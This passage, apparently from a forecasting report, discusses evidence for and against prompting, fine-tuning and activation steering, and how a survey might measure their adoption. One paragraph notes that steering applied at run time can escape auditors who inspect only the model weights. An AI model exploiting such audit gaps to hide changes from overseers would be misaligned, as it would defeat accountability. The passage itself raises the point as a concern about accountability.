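A "yes" to the third question would be evidence against Greenblatt's forecast. A well-run experiment that showed no gain on two successive versions would be evidence against steering, and much stronger evidence if steering also failed where it is most likely to work, such as against hostile users or when good examples are scarce.

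The strongest evidence against prompting would be a fair experiment in which another method beat the best prompt by at least 5 points on two successive versions and had no worse side effects. A "yes" to the last question would also suggest that prompting was becoming less important as weight updates replaced written notes.

If fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples added less than 2 points to the score of a well-written prompt, customer fine-tuning would look unnecessary for most businesses. That result would not be evidence against developer training.

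### Why adoption may remain uncertain

An adoption survey would need only a few hundred deployed systems, but they would have to be chosen at random. If about 30% of systems use customer fine-tuning, a random sample of roughly 320 would measure that share to within 5 percentage points. If none of 300 randomly chosen systems used steering, its true share would probably be below 1%. Drawing such a sample would be hard because nobody has a complete list of deployed systems, and companies may refuse to answer.

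Many companies also couldn't give a full answer, because they don't know whether the provider of a closed model is steering it. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering can complicate accountability because software can apply it while the model runs, without changing the weights. An auditor who inspected only the model file would miss the steering. A reliable count would require access to the software that runs the model, or honest disclosure by the provider.

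Forecasters also have to specify whether they measure deployment share by company or by request. If 5 of 100 companies fine-tune their models but handle 60% of all customer requests, fine-tuning's share is 5% by company and 60% by request.

Blurred categories would cause disagreement even if every company answered fully. A survey could ask whether each company changed the input text, the stored weights or the activations while the model ran. It would then count both a steering vector saved as a bias and GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen as weight changes. A survey that classified changes by how they work would count both as steering, and so could report a higher share for steering from the same systems.
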